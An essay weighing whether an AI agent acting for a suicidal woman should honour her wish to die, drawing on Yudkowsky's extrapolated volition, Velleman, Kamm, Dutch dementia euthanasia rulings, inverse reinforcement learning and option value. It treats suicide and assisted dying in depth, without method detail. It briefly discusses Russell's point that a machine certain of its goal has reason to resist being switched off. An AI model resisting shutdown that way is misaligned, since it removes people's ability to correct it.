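In *The Ethics of Homicide* (1978), Philip Devine argues that a rational choice requires some knowledge of what one is choosing, either from experience or from others who have experienced it. Since nobody has that knowledge of death, he argues, nobody can rationally choose it, even with perfect information about life.

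If death is permanent, the dead experience nothing, so Ruth is not missing information that someone else might have. And if we could not compare death with anything, as Devine argues, we could not rationally prefer living to it either, but most people's preference for living seems rational.

Cholbi (2022), in *The Rationality of Suicide and the Meaningfulness of Life*, describes the choice in a way that avoids Devine's problem. Mortal beings do not choose whether to die, so suicide changes only when death comes. A person who dies by suicide gives up future time, which she cannot save or recover. She therefore needs to judge what that time would be worth to her, which requires knowing about life.

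Someone could object that suicide is neither rational nor irrational. We call an ordinary decision rational partly because of how it serves the person afterwards, and after a suicide the person no longer exists. On this view, the fitting response to someone who says she wants to die is horror and pity, which Brandt's account leaves out.

The objection is right that Ruth's agent would treat her badly if it judged her reasoning before showing any concern for her. But we also judge decisions by the evidence available when people make them, whatever happens later. If Ruth wants to die because she believes that no treatment exists, and one does, her decision rests on a mistake. Someone who refuses to call it irrational gives up a good reason to try to change her mind.

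Cholbi thinks a person can have a reason to give up her future if she has good grounds for believing that it holds nothing worth pursuing for its own sake. He recognises this among other reasons, such as expected suffering. The two can conflict, since someone with a painful illness may still have aims worth living for. He also points out that people are good at finding new aims, even in terrible conditions, and the survey of locked-in patients suggests the same. A person in despair can easily overlook this and conclude too soon that her future holds nothing.

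### Extrapolated volition

AI researchers have proposed a version of the informed adviser as an aim for machines. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) suggests that a very powerful AI should act on what humankind would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wished to be. In its simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's *decision* is to take box A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, so giving him box A would not really help him.

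Yudkowsky gives four ways of describing what would go wrong:

1. Fred would be disappointed by box A.
2. He would look back and wish he had chosen box B.
3. He wanted the diamond, and asked for box A only because he thought it was there.
4. He would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

The first two points do not apply to Ruth's death, because she could not be disappointed or look back. An agent that relied on predicted regret would find none after a fatal mistake. It would have to consider the other two points, or ask how Ruth would look back on her wish if she lived. If what she wants is relief, her request to die may be like Fred's request for box A.

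Yudkowsky describes an extrapolated volition by its "distance" from the actual person. The distance is short if she would readily agree with the volition once someone explained it, medium if she would need a lot of education and argument before agreeing, and long if she could not understand it at all. He also uses "spread" for unpredictability and "muddle" for self-contradiction. If Ruth wants to live whenever she is with her sister and to die whenever she is alone, her volition is muddled.

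These distinctions limit what an agent may do in Ruth's name. Yudkowsky thinks that a human friend should not extrapolate someone's wishes past the point where that person would readily agree, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". So if Ruth has listened to her friend and still wants to die, he should not claim that her true self agrees with him. He might still have other reasons to try to keep her alive, but they would have to be his own or society's.

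That does not mean a powerful agent should do what Ruth asks. Yudkowsky imagines a genie that explains to Fred why his wish is dangerous, then grants it anyway when Fred angrily tells it to stop arguing. Yudkowsky denies that the genie has helped Fred, and sees little moral difference between killing someone this way and shooting him. An agent that warned Ruth and then brought about her death would be much like that genie.

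He also wants the AI to be cautious about "yes" and to listen carefully for "no". A warning from a distant future self that you will regret something deserves attention even if you cannot fully understand it, but an instruction to do something drastic needs much stronger support. Where a volition is too unpredictable or contradictory, the AI should leave the question open or call a programmer rather than guess. Doubt about Ruth's volition therefore counts against bringing about her death and in favour of keeping her options open.

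Yudkowsky does not apply this to a wish to die, and his proposal would not normally decide an individual case. It extrapolates the wishes of humankind together, and he hopes the result would be a few general rules rather than the management of each person's life. He rejects starting from each individual's volition alone, partly because infants and people with brain damage may lack the complexity to want to be rescued, even when their wishes are extrapolated. The same might be true of someone whose depression has taken away nearly all her desires.

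A later statement of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes extrapolating what people would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments, and had more self-knowledge and self-control. The AI should act where these extrapolated wishes agree and leave people alone where they don't. Nearly everyone might agree that the AI should protect a person in a brief crisis. But people disagree deeply about assisted dying, and if they would still disagree after extrapolation, the AI would have to leave that decision to them.

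The page also gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice without knowing that it is unsafe to drink. Bringing it would not be helpful. The example excludes a friend who wants to be harmed, so it supports correcting an ignorant request but does not cover an informed wish like Ruth's. In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky writes that he would decline to help with some things even if people's extrapolated wishes clearly favoured them, and that the AI could properly do the same. He does not say whether a person's death is one of them.

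None of this describes a working system. Arbital presents extrapolated volition as far too difficult for anyone's first attempt at a highly advanced AI.

### One person's extrapolated volition

Muehlhauser and Williamson ask whether the objections to ideal advisers also count against extrapolating one person's wishes, since humankind's volition may depend on the volitions of individuals. They note that this task is less demanding than that of a theory like Railton's, because the extrapolation only has to help an AI find out roughly what is valuable to someone.

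In one model, inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI would simulate many versions of a person, starting from different times in her life and developing in different ways. Some of these versions would form a parliament, where they would vote and trade votes. This lets Sobel's many voices reach a decision, and no version has to live through every life and forget each one.

For a wish to die, much depends on who sits in the parliament. If most of the members developed from Ruth as she was during her illness, their vote may only show how the AI selected them. The trading matters too. Suppose there are 100 members with one unit of influence each. Thirty favour her death and care about nothing else, while seventy favour her living but divide their influence equally among three issues. On the question of her death, the thirty have 30 units and the seventy have about 23, so the minority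 wins. The majority could prevent this by noticing that the other two issues matter only if Ruth is alive, and putting all 70 units into keeping her alive. (These numbers only illustrate the voting rule. Nobody can assemble such a parliament for a real person.)

Sobel's last objection is that an idealised self might find the actual person's life so limited compared with its own that it judged her better off dead. People sometimes react like this to the thought of severe brain damage. Muehlhauser and Williamson accept that death may sometimes be good for a person, but the adviser's judgement would reflect how far her life fell short of its own, even if her life was worth living. They doubt that the parliament solves this.

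In a comment under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky suggests that the adviser would be making the common human mistake of judging outcomes as gains or losses from its current position. Losses typically feel about two to two and a half times as large as equal gains. He proposes that the AI should turn these reactions into judgements about the outcomes themselves. The adviser would then no longer see an ordinary life as a terrible loss, and would know how much joy the actual person could get from small improvements.

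But loss aversion alone does not produce Sobel's result. Suppose the adviser's own life is worth 100, Ruth's is worth 10 and death is worth 0, and the adviser counts every loss double. Ruth's life is then a loss of 90, counted as −180, and death is a loss of 100, counted as −200, so the adviser still ranks her life above death. The ranking reverses only if the adviser treats her life as a loss and death as neutral. People may do this when they call a disability worse than death, because they can picture losing their health but tend to picture death as nothing at all.

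Another commenter argues that if the AI can construct the idealised person, it can raise the actual person to the same level, so death would be bad advice. This doesn't follow, because the AI could predict what a healthy Ruth would say without knowing how to make her healthy. But the commenter is right about the next step. If the adviser finds her life poor because of something that could change, the agent should try to change it.

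A reader of the Arbital page proposes limiting the adviser to knowledge and skills that the person could acquire with enough time. The adviser would then regard her as misinformed instead of hopeless, and would know how she could improve her situation. The reader makes an exception for someone who already has suicidal tendencies, as Ruth does. Even so, such an adviser would know every treatment Ruth had not tried, which would be useful whatever it recommended.

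### Whether basic human values could favour death

If everyone would want to live once fully informed, an agent could treat any wish to die as a mistake. One contributor to an online forum argued that people do not desire death as such, so a request to die from someone who is not terminally ill probably rests on confusion. Others replied that a claim about typical people does not cover everyone, and that a single exception would refute the claim that human values can never favour death.

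The critics are right that nothing in the idea of an informed desire guarantees that it will be a desire to live, and it would be circular to count a person as fully informed only if she wanted to live. Some contributors suggested respecting a wish to die in a person with an unusual psychology and correcting it in a typical person who is misguided. But unusual values are not an illness, and a typical person may want to die for reasons that information alone would not change.

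An agent would still have great difficulty identifying the exceptions. Suppose that one in a thousand sincere wishes to die comes from basic values that would survive full information, and that a test correctly classifies 95% of wishes of each kind. Among 1,000 wishes, the test would probably identify the one exception, but it would also misidentify about 50 of the other 999 as exceptions. A wish that passed the test would therefore have less than a 2% chance of being an exception. These figures are invented, and nobody has such a test. The result would be more reliable if exceptions were more common, but nobody knows how common they are, and an agent that extrapolates Ruth's wishes has no independent way to check its answer.

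## Respecting a choice and bringing about a death

Suppose Ruth's agent somehow knew that her wish to die was informed, lasting and her own. It might honour the wish because the decision is hers to make, or because death is what she wants. People who defend a right to die often give both reasons, but each requires something different of the agent.

### Choosing and wanting

Suppose Ruth has always wanted a yellow kitchen. A friend who cares only about satisfying her desires has a reason to paint it while she is away, even if she hasn't asked, whereas a friend who respects her choices will wait for her to decide. A person's choice may also differ from what she most wants. If a guest longs for a cigarette but declines one, a host who respects that choice won't leave a packet beside her plate.

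An agent can often respect a choice by not interfering, but satisfying a desire may require someone to bring about the thing desired. David Velleman's *Against the Right to Die* (1992) draws a related distinction between two ways of valuing a person's autonomy: treating her capacity to decide as a limit on what we may do to her, and trying to give her as many options as possible. A doctor who forces nothing on a patient has respected his autonomy, even if she hasn't given him every option he would like.

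A pure satisfier would aim only to satisfy Ruth's desires. If it inferred from her diary that she wanted to be dead, it would have the same reason to bring about her death as if she had asked. A request would only be evidence of the wish, so an agent that was already confident wouldn't need one. It might even avoid asking, since the question could upset her. Nearly everyone would consider it murder if the agent then killed her without a request.

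The satisfier could count Ruth's desire to be asked, which she surely has. But a strong enough wish to be dead would outweigh that desire, and someone too depressed to care whether anybody asked her would lose even this protection. The agent therefore needs a separate rule of consent, under which it may not bring about a person's death unless she has competently decided on it and asked for it. The rule has to hold however strong the agent thinks her wish is.

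Consent removes one objection to bringing about a person's death, but it doesn't give an agent a reason to do it. If the desire theory requires concurrence, so that fulfilling a desire benefits a person only if she still has it at the time, an agent could have Ruth's full consent and still do her no good by fulfilling her wish to be dead.

### The case for a right to choose death

The usual argument for a right to choose death starts from choice. Put together from several writers, it has four premises:

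1. A competent adult is entitled to decide matters that mainly concern herself, even if she decides badly.
2. When and how she dies is such a matter.
3. Her right to life is hers to waive, so a person who helps her to die at her request does not violate it.
4. The state may check that her decision is informed, stable and free, but it may not deny everyone the chance to show that it is.

The conclusion is that the state may not forbid a willing doctor to help a competent person who has decided to die.

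John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of the first premise in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good is not a sufficient reason. But he also thought we may pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. Someone who keeps a friend safe through a suicidal crisis may likewise be protecting what that friend wants.

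The American philosopher Joel Feinberg defended the third premise in 1978. He argued that a person can waive her right to life without giving it up. A landowner who lets you cross her field still owns it and can tell you to leave. In the same way, a person who has asked for help to die can change her mind at any moment. In *Harm to Self* (1986), Feinberg held that others may prevent someone from harming herself only if her choice is not voluntary enough. The more serious the harm and the harder it is to undo, the more voluntary the choice must be, so the standard is highest for death and the right to choose it is much narrower in practice than it first seems.

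The best-known source for the other two premises is *The Philosopher's Brief* (Dworkin, Nagel and colleagues, 1996), which six philosophers submitted to the United States Supreme Court in support of terminally ill patients. They argue that decisions about death, like decisions about religion, express a person's convictions about why life has value, and that a government should not impose one answer on everybody. They accept that some patients may choose death by mistake, but reply that a ban leads to the opposite mistake, forcing people to live on in a condition they reasonably find intolerable. They claim only a right to the help of a *willing* doctor.

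Dworkin and colleagues concede that a state might argue that people who want to die but are not terminally ill are very likely to be grateful later if someone stops them. They leave open whether this would justify refusing all such people a doctor's help, so their argument does not establish that Ruth has the right unless she is terminally ill. In June 1997 the Court ruled unanimously against the right they claimed, although according to The New York Review of Books, five of the six justices who wrote opinions did not reject it in principle.

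The brief relies heavily on a comparison with refusing treatment. If a doctor may switch off a respirator because the patient wants to die, Dworkin and colleagues see no moral reason why she may not help him to die more directly. In an essay published the same year as the ruling, Kamm objects that the right to refuse treatment extends much further. A competent patient may refuse treatment even if it would cure him and his death would plainly be bad for him, because otherwise the doctor would have to force it on him. If she doesn't help him die, she may only be leaving him alone, which often violates none of his rights.

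Kamm defends some assisted deaths with a different argument. With consent, doctors may relieve a dying patient's pain even if they foresee that this will shorten her life. They may also intend a lesser harm, such as an amputation, for her greater good. Kamm concludes that when death is the lesser evil, they may sometimes intend that too. This argument requires both the patient's consent and a judgement that death is better for her. Kamm thinks it is strongest for physical pain. For psychological suffering, she proposes asking whether we would give a drug to relieve it if we foresaw that the drug would quickly kill the patient. If we would not, she argues, we may not help the patient to die to relieve that suffering either.

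### Whether a person's worth is hers to discard

Immanuel Kant thought people have a worth that does not depend on how much they enjoy their lives or how useful they are to anyone. He called this worth dignity and based it on our capacity to reason and set ourselves aims. On his view, someone who ends her life to escape suffering treats herself merely as a means to comfort.

Velleman develops this argument in *A Right of Self-Termination?* (1999). He borrows Stephen Darwall's view that what is good for a person is whatever it would be rational to want for her sake. On this view, her good matters only because she matters. People who are ashamed of themselves can feel worthless and so stop caring whether things go well or badly for them. If they really were worthless, Velleman argues, they would be right not to care. We therefore can't justify a death by its benefit to someone while denying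 that she has any worth of her own.

He concludes that we should generally defer to a person about what is good for her, but not about whether she matters. Ruth is the best authority on whether her days are miserable, but if she says that she wants to die because she is worthless, her agent has no reason to take her word that she is worthless.

Velleman goes further and concludes that it is wrong for anyone to end her life just because it isn't worth living. He argues that this would exchange a person for benefits that matter only because she does. Kamm replies that someone in unbearable pain can acknowledge the great value of being a person and still think that very bad conditions overshadow it. Velleman answers that such conditions can't overshadow it, because something whose value depends on the person can't outweigh the person.

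This doesn't seem to settle the matter. A friend who hopes a dying woman's suffering will end soon hopes this for her sake and doesn't regard her as worthless. The woman could want it to end out of the same concern for herself. Velleman himself says that respecting people does not always mean keeping them in existence. He thinks death can be justified when pain has become the whole of a person's life and has permanently destroyed her ability to pursue any aim but relief. But by then she can hardly make a fully rational choice, so he doubts that a right to choose is the proper basis for helping her die.

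Mill's exception to individual liberty is another difficulty for the right to die. He thought the law should not enforce a contract to sell oneself into slavery, because the principle of freedom cannot require that people be free to give up their freedom. Death also prevents all later choices, so the exception might seem to cover it.

Feinberg replied that someone who is truly sovereign over her own life must be able to give even her freedom away. He thought the state could still refuse to enforce slavery contracts, because it can't reliably tell which of them are voluntary. The cases also differ in that a slave lives on under another person's power and may want her freedom back, whereas nobody holds a dead person against her will. But a slave can be freed. Velleman thinks the two cases are alike because in both a person treats herself as something to be traded. The comparison at least shows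 that consent does not make every agreement acceptable, so a defender of the right to die has to explain why consent is enough in this case.

### Harm from having the option

In *Against the Right to Die*, Velleman assumes for the sake of argument that patients never choose death by mistake. He argues that offering them the choice can still harm them.

The argument relies on work by the economist Thomas Schelling and the philosopher Gerald Dworkin on why people can be better off with fewer options. A night cashier who can't open the safe is a less attractive target for robbers. If he can open it, doing so may be his best choice once a robber points a gun at him, but he would have been better off without the option. Similarly, once I invite you to dinner, you can no longer stay away without refusing.

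People ordinarily stay alive without having to decide to. Once a hospital offers a patient help to die, her survival looks like her own decision, and others may expect her to justify it. If she is ill and depends on their company, she may find it hard to persuade them, or may assume that she would, even if nobody says anything. She may then reasonably choose to die, although she would have been better off without the offer. Velleman compares this to duelling. A man may rationally accept a challenge if his society despises anyone who declines, but abolishing duels removes most people's reason to fight them.

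Velleman concludes that the law should at most permit doctors to help and never require them to offer. Dworkin and colleagues see family influence differently, arguing that a dying person is entitled to hear what her relatives think and to act on it, and that the criminal law puts more pressure on her than her relatives do. Velleman also admits that the right to refuse treatment creates the same burden. We accept it in that case because people are entitled not to have treatment forced on them. He would also accept it if people had a similar right to choose death, so his second argument depends on there being no such right.

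The size of the harm is an empirical question. Many people in the Oregon figures worried about being a burden, but this doesn't show that the law caused the worry. Having the option of an assisted death seems to have made life easier for the eight Belgian patients who put it off after doctors had approved it.

Velleman's argument still gives an agent a reason not to suggest death to Ruth as one of her options. If an agent she trusts lists death alongside physiotherapy and a new flat, she may conclude that it thinks she should consider dying. But the agent should ask her about suicidal thoughts if it has reason to worry.

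### What later gladness proves

In 1973 a gas explosion in Texas killed Dax Cowart's father and left Cowart, who was 25, blind and severely burned. He repeatedly asked his doctors to stop his treatment, which was extremely painful, and a psychiatrist found him competent to decide. The doctors continued the treatment with his mother's consent. Cowart later became a lawyer, married, and said he was happy to be alive. He also maintained until his death in 2019 that the doctors should have let him refuse. He said he would want the same choice again, even knowing how his life would turn out.

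His gladness is consistent with his complaint, though some people disagree. His gladness is good evidence that surviving was better for him than he had expected, and on a theory that counts future desires, it may show that the treatment was in his interest. But it does not show that anyone was entitled to impose the treatment. If the police wrongly arrest a man on his way to the airport and his plane then crashes, he may be very glad of the arrest, but the police still wronged him.

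His complaint doesn't prove that the doctors acted wrongly either, since a person can be mistaken about his own rights. His gladness is also only one case. Some people whom doctors treat against their will are never glad of it, and they may be less likely to become well known. We also can't ask the patients who refused treatment and died whether they would have been glad to be treated.

Other people treated Cowart for many months against his steady and competent refusal. His case doesn't show that anyone should have helped him to die, and it is a poor guide to a suicidal crisis, which may pass within hours. People's later gladness is more relevant in such a crisis. If most survivors are glad that somebody stepped in, this is evidence that their wish to die was not a considered decision. Cowart also complained that his doctors had done too little for his pain. Better pain relief might have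 made the treatment bearable, and they could have provided it without overriding him.

### An earlier decision against a later wish

Cowart was competent throughout. Dementia raises a harder problem, because a person may make a decision while competent and later be unable to confirm or revoke it. Dworkin (1986) points out in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* that we can consider such a person as she is now or in light of her whole life, and that the two views can conflict.

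His best-known example is Margo, who has Alzheimer's disease and is always cheerful. Suppose that years ago she signed an advance directive, a document in which a competent person states how others should treat her if she loses the ability to decide. In it, she asked that nobody prolong her life if she developed dementia. She now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

Dworkin thinks her carers should follow the directive. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a song or avoiding pain, from critical interests, which concern what a person thinks makes her life good as a whole. Margo still has experiential interests in living. But Dworkin thinks her critical interests, which she formed while she could reflect on them and never withdrew, take priority.

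Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, replies that carers should sometimes disregard a directive that would hasten a patient's death when the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, questions Dworkin's assumption that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests. If Margo can still value things, she has current views as well as her earlier ones.

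The desire theory of well-being gives different answers depending on whether it requires concurrence, meaning that a person must still have a desire when it is fulfilled. If it does, following the directive does not satisfy Margo's old desire, because she no longer has it. If it does not, following the directive may satisfy that desire. Respect for choice avoids this problem, since people can respect a decision after the person has forgotten making it. But it is unclear whether they owe that respect to a decision that harms the cheerful woman Margo is now.

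The Dutch courts ruled on a case of this kind. Wijsbek and Nys (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, call the patient Mrs Cornel. She was diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease in 2012, after her mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home with dementia. Her directive asked for euthanasia at a point when she could no longer live at home with her husband but was still fairly aware. In 2015 she changed this to ask for it when *she* thought the time was right.

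She entered a nursing home in March 2016, at 74. She was often anxious and angry, and searched for her husband at night. She told the staff about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. But her doctor asked three times whether to help her die, and she never said yes. According to Buijsen (2022), in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*, she gave answers such as "not now". The doctor consulted two independent physicians and the family, who all agreed that she was suffering unbearably and that the conditions in her directive were met. The doctor then carried out the euthanasia without telling her beforehand.

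A review committee found that the doctor had broken the rules, partly because the two versions of the directive conflicted. Prosecutors charged her, in the first such case since the Dutch euthanasia law took effect in 2002, but a district court acquitted her. The Dutch Supreme Court (2020) upheld the acquittal and ruled that a doctor may follow a written request from a patient with advanced dementia if the request specifically covers that situation and the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. The doctor should consult two independent physicians, and may use other evidence of what the patient intended to interpret the wording. The doctor may not go ahead if the patient's words or behaviour show that their condition is not the one described in the request.

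Buijsen criticises the Court for not mentioning the right to life or the other fundamental rights involved. He also explains that, under the ruling, a patient who has lost the ability to form a will does not automatically revoke her directive by saying something that contradicts it. Wijsbek and Nys defend the outcome, arguing that Mrs Cornel did not understand what she was being asked, so her answers could not count as a change of mind. Because she was suffering, her directive also agreed with her present interests, whereas Margo's conflicts with hers. For a patient like Margo, they think it matters whether the directive refuses treatment or asks for death. Treating her against her earlier refusal would violate her autonomy, but declining to kill her would not, because nobody has a right to be killed.

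Such cases are rare. Dutch doctors reported 947 assisted deaths of people with dementia from 2012 to 2019, and only 14 of these relied on an advance directive.

Mrs Cornel's "not now" is still troubling. A person who can't give valid consent may still be able to object, so an agent could require both an earlier request and no present objection. This rule would fail some people who meant their directives to apply whatever they later said. But it would protect people whose directives others had misread, and an agent can't correct that mistake after the person has died.

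Earlier decisions can favour living too. If Daniel, while calm, asked his sister to stay with him during a crisis, she can honour that request even if he tells her to leave when the crisis comes. He can change the arrangement once he is calm again.

### Other people's preferences

So far the argument has concerned only what the person herself wants or decides. Preference utilitarianism also counts the preferences of her family, friends, carers and anyone else her death would affect.

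It seems right to consider other people's preferences too. Velleman, who had cancer himself, remarks that a tumour rarely affects fewer people than an extended family. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Aquinas argued that suicide injures the community, and Aristotle thought that it somehow wrongs the state. But adding up everyone's preferences makes the value of a person's life depend on facts that seem irrelevant to her claim to it.

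Suppose two women have the same wish to die and the same prospects. One has a large family who badly want her to live, and the other has nobody. Other things being equal, the theory gives a stronger reason to save the first woman, although the second may need help more. The result can be even worse if relatives would rather a person were gone. If she wants to live with a strength of 10, and twelve tired relatives each have an opposing preference of strength 1, the sum favours her death by 12 to 10. (These numbers are invented to show what is wrong with simply adding preferences. Nobody's right to live depends on such a sum.)

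Preference utilitarians have tried to avoid these results. Hare thought that people should live by firm rules in everyday life, including a rule against killing, because they calculate badly and favour themselves. Ronald Dworkin argued in 1977 that a fair count should leave out preferences about what other people get. Hare's rule might protect the woman with tired relatives, but it would do so because killing tends to have bad results overall, and many people think the reason should be that her life is hers. Dworkin's proposal might also protect her, but it would not exclude a relative's wish for more free time.

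Many people think that the total of other people's preferences is the wrong kind of reason for keeping a dying woman alive or for letting her die. Relatives who insist on painful treatment she has refused, because they can't bear to lose her, make her suffer for their sake. If they let her die because caring for her is tiring, they give up her life for their convenience.

Other people are still relevant. A parent may have obligations to her young children that make it wrong for her to leave them, and these don't depend on how many people would miss her. Other people also matter to an agent that counts only Ruth's own preferences, because she cares what happens to them.

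## A machine unsure of the wish and an act that cannot be undone

Ruth's agent has to infer what she values from what she says and does. If it infers wrongly and brings about her death, it cannot correct the mistake.

### Learning values from conduct

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer gives a machine a reward function, which scores outcomes, and the machine learns to act in ways that score well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from someone's actions and looks for the reward function that would explain them. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave two reasons in 2000 for studying this problem. It could help model how people and animals learn, and it could give a machine a reward function to act on. Developers of language models use a related method, in which people compare answers and a program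 learns to predict which ones they will prefer.

People sometimes choose what they value less, so these methods have to allow for mistakes. As Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, the most common assumption is that a person chooses an option with probability proportional to exp(β*U*), where *U* is the option's value to her and β measures how reliably she picks the better one. If tea is worth 2 more to her than coffee and β is 1, she picks tea about 88% of the time. She would pick it just as often if the difference were 1 and β were 2, so her choices alone do not show how much she prefers it.

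This assumption treats mistakes as random, so that they even out over many choices. But if Ruth turns down thirty invitations because she is depressed and wrongly expects to be miserable, her mistakes are all in the same direction, and the agent will conclude that she dislikes company.

### Russell's uncertain machine

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell proposed that a machine should aim only to realise people's preferences, should start out uncertain what they are, and should treat human behaviour as its main evidence about them. He was mainly concerned with keeping machines under control. A machine that is certain of its goal has a reason to stop anyone switching it off, but an uncertain machine can take the attempt as a sign that it was about to do something people don't want, which gives it a reason to let them switch it off.

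Suppose Ruth's agent assigns a 50% probability to a flat being worth +10 to her and 50% to it being worth −10. If it rents the flat without asking, the expected value is 0. If it asks first, and she accepts the flat only when it would be good for her, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 = 5. But if she misjudges flats 30% of the time, the expected value of asking falls to 0.5 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.3 × 10 = 2, and if her answers are no better than chance, it falls to 0.

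So the agent's deference to Ruth is only as sound as her judgement. When she asks to die, the agent is unsure of that judgement, and her permission does not remove the doubt.

### The same conduct from different values

An uncertain machine might hope to learn the answer by watching for long enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that watching is not enough. They divide a person into a reward function *R*, which represents what she values, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into conduct and includes all her biases and errors. Her conduct in every possible situation is her policy π, so

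*p*(*R*) = π.

The machine has π and must find *R*. But for any *R*, some planner produces π, because a planner can produce π whatever the values are. So even a machine that could predict everything Ruth would ever say and do could not tell from that alone what she values.

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure the simplicity of each explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that the person values nothing and happens to behave as she does. Another is that she values doing exactly what she does, and so never makes a mistake. The explanation we would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to describe human biases in detail. And if we reverse both the values and the planner, so that the person wants the opposite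 and reliably fails to get it, the explanation fits equally well and is hardly any longer.

At least three explanations fit everything Ruth has said:

| What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Being dead | She judges her options correctly. |
| Relief from suffering | She wrongly believes that nothing else will bring it. |
| Staying alive | She reliably asks for the opposite of what she values. |

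Her conduct doesn't rule out the third, but nobody would take it seriously. We reject it because we already assume that people tend to pursue what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour cannot come from observation alone. People share many of these assumptions, which is why they often agree about one another's mistakes.

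Only the first two explanations matter in practice. An agent could ask Ruth whether she would still want to die if the pain stopped, but her answer is more conduct to interpret, and interpreting it requires an assumption about how well she can predict her own feelings. The agent will lean towards the first explanation if its designers assume that people choose roughly in line with their values, and towards the second if they assume that despair makes people overlook alternatives. Clinical experience such as Shneidman's supports the second assumption for many suicidal people, so the designers need not choose arbitrarily, but they cannot leave the choice to the data.

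### Later work on the problem

Researchers have since looked for assumptions that would narrow the possibilities. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the reward function could be identified exactly if we knew some way of behaving whose expected reward is zero in every situation. For Ruth, someone would have to decide what counts as zero, and giving that value to death would already settle part of the question. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) warns that any such method will still produce a reward function when the person does not choose in the way it assumes, but that function might not be the person's own.

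Sometimes the failure is visible. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a simulation of 100 drives by a driver with limited attention. A standard method, which assumed that the driver noticed everything, could not explain the driving, whatever values it attributed to the driver. This offers some hope that a machine could notice limited attention, but the result depended on the researchers assuming a good deal about how drivers plan.

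Many people are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a machine that watches such a person try things and improve. If the machine assumes only that her average shortfall from the best option shrinks towards zero, it can eventually find that option by copying her latest choice, but it cannot learn how strongly she prefers it. It can learn the strength of her preference if it also assumes that she chooses according to the exponential rule above and that her estimates of the options become accurate.

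Both results depend on repeated attempts, but nobody can try death and then change their mind about it. Ruth can try a new treatment or a different home, and the agent could learn from what she does next. It would also need to know how strong her preferences are, because it has to weigh the harm of making her wait against the harm of a mistake.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a person whose perception of results is distorted. Suppose Ruth's evenings with friends go well 80% of the time and her evenings alone 40% of the time, but she registers only half of the good ones. To her, they seem to go well 40% and 20% of the time. A woman with accurate perception whose evenings really were that poor would behave in exactly the same way, if both started with the same expectations and learned by the same rule. Ruth may need treatment for depression and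 the other woman may need better company, but a machine that saw only their choices would have to guess which of them was biased.

The machine can sometimes do better by intervening. Biechy and colleagues show this for confirmation bias, where a person who expects an option to be good discounts evidence that it isn't. If the machine makes the option fail several times in a row, an unbiased person gives up on it, while a biased one keeps choosing it. The test does not work for every bias, and the machine would learn nothing from it about the distortion in Ruth's case, because she already sees bad evenings as bad. Making things go wrong for someone in despair would also be cruel. With Ruth's agreement, an agent could instead arrange some evenings that were very likely to go well and see whether she wanted more of them.

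### The value of keeping a choice open

An agent that is unsure now may be more certain later. Economists say that waiting has option value when it lets someone decide with information they don't yet have. They first applied the idea to projects that destroy part of the natural environment. People can postpone such projects but not reverse them.

Burri (2019) applies the idea of option value to life and death in *The Option Value of Life*. Her example is a student who is thinking of buying a laptop and will hear within four days whether she has a job that comes with one. It makes more sense for her to wait, even though buying the laptop today may look worthwhile on average. Burri gives three conditions for waiting to have option value. The person must be able to postpone the decision, the act must be at least partly irreversible, and news must be coming that she could still act on.

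Death fully meets the second condition. Whether the third is met depends on the case, but someone with a new diagnosis, an untried treatment or a housing application can expect news. In Burri's model, the case for waiting depends on how likely good news is and how good it would be. It doesn't depend on how bad the news could be, because the decision would still be open after bad news. A person in despair tends to dwell on how bad things could get, which in this model doesn't affect the case for waiting.

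Waiting can also prolong a person's suffering. Burri thinks that this suffering can be bad enough to outweigh the value of waiting, and she favours making assisted dying more widely available. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck suggested that taboos against suicide are useful because suicidal people ignore option value. Burri replies that it might be better to relieve their suffering and help them see why their situation may be less hopeless than it seems. Her advice suits an agent well, since relief makes waiting easier and may itself be the improvement that makes waiting worthwhile.

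### How long a policy should wait

Suppose that somebody has to set a rule for an agent that receives many requests to die. Assume, for the sake of argument, that the agent may act on a wish that is lasting and endorsed, and that 90% of the requests express such a wish. The other 10% are mistakes. A wrongful death costs 100, and a year's delay costs each sincere person 5. Each year reveals half of the mistakes that remain. (These figures are invented to show how such a rule behaves. They say nothing about the worth of anybody's life, and no one can use them to decide about their own.)

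For each request, the first year of delay gains

0.10 × ½ × 100 = 5.0

and costs

0.90 × 5 = 4.5,

so the agent should wait. By the end of that year, half of the mistakes have come to light, and of every 95 requests that remain, 5 are mistakes. For each of these requests, the second year gains 0.053 × ½ × 100 = 2.6 and costs 0.947 × 5 = 4.7. The rule therefore justifies one year of delay and no more, because each later year would find fewer mistakes while making almost as many sincere people wait.

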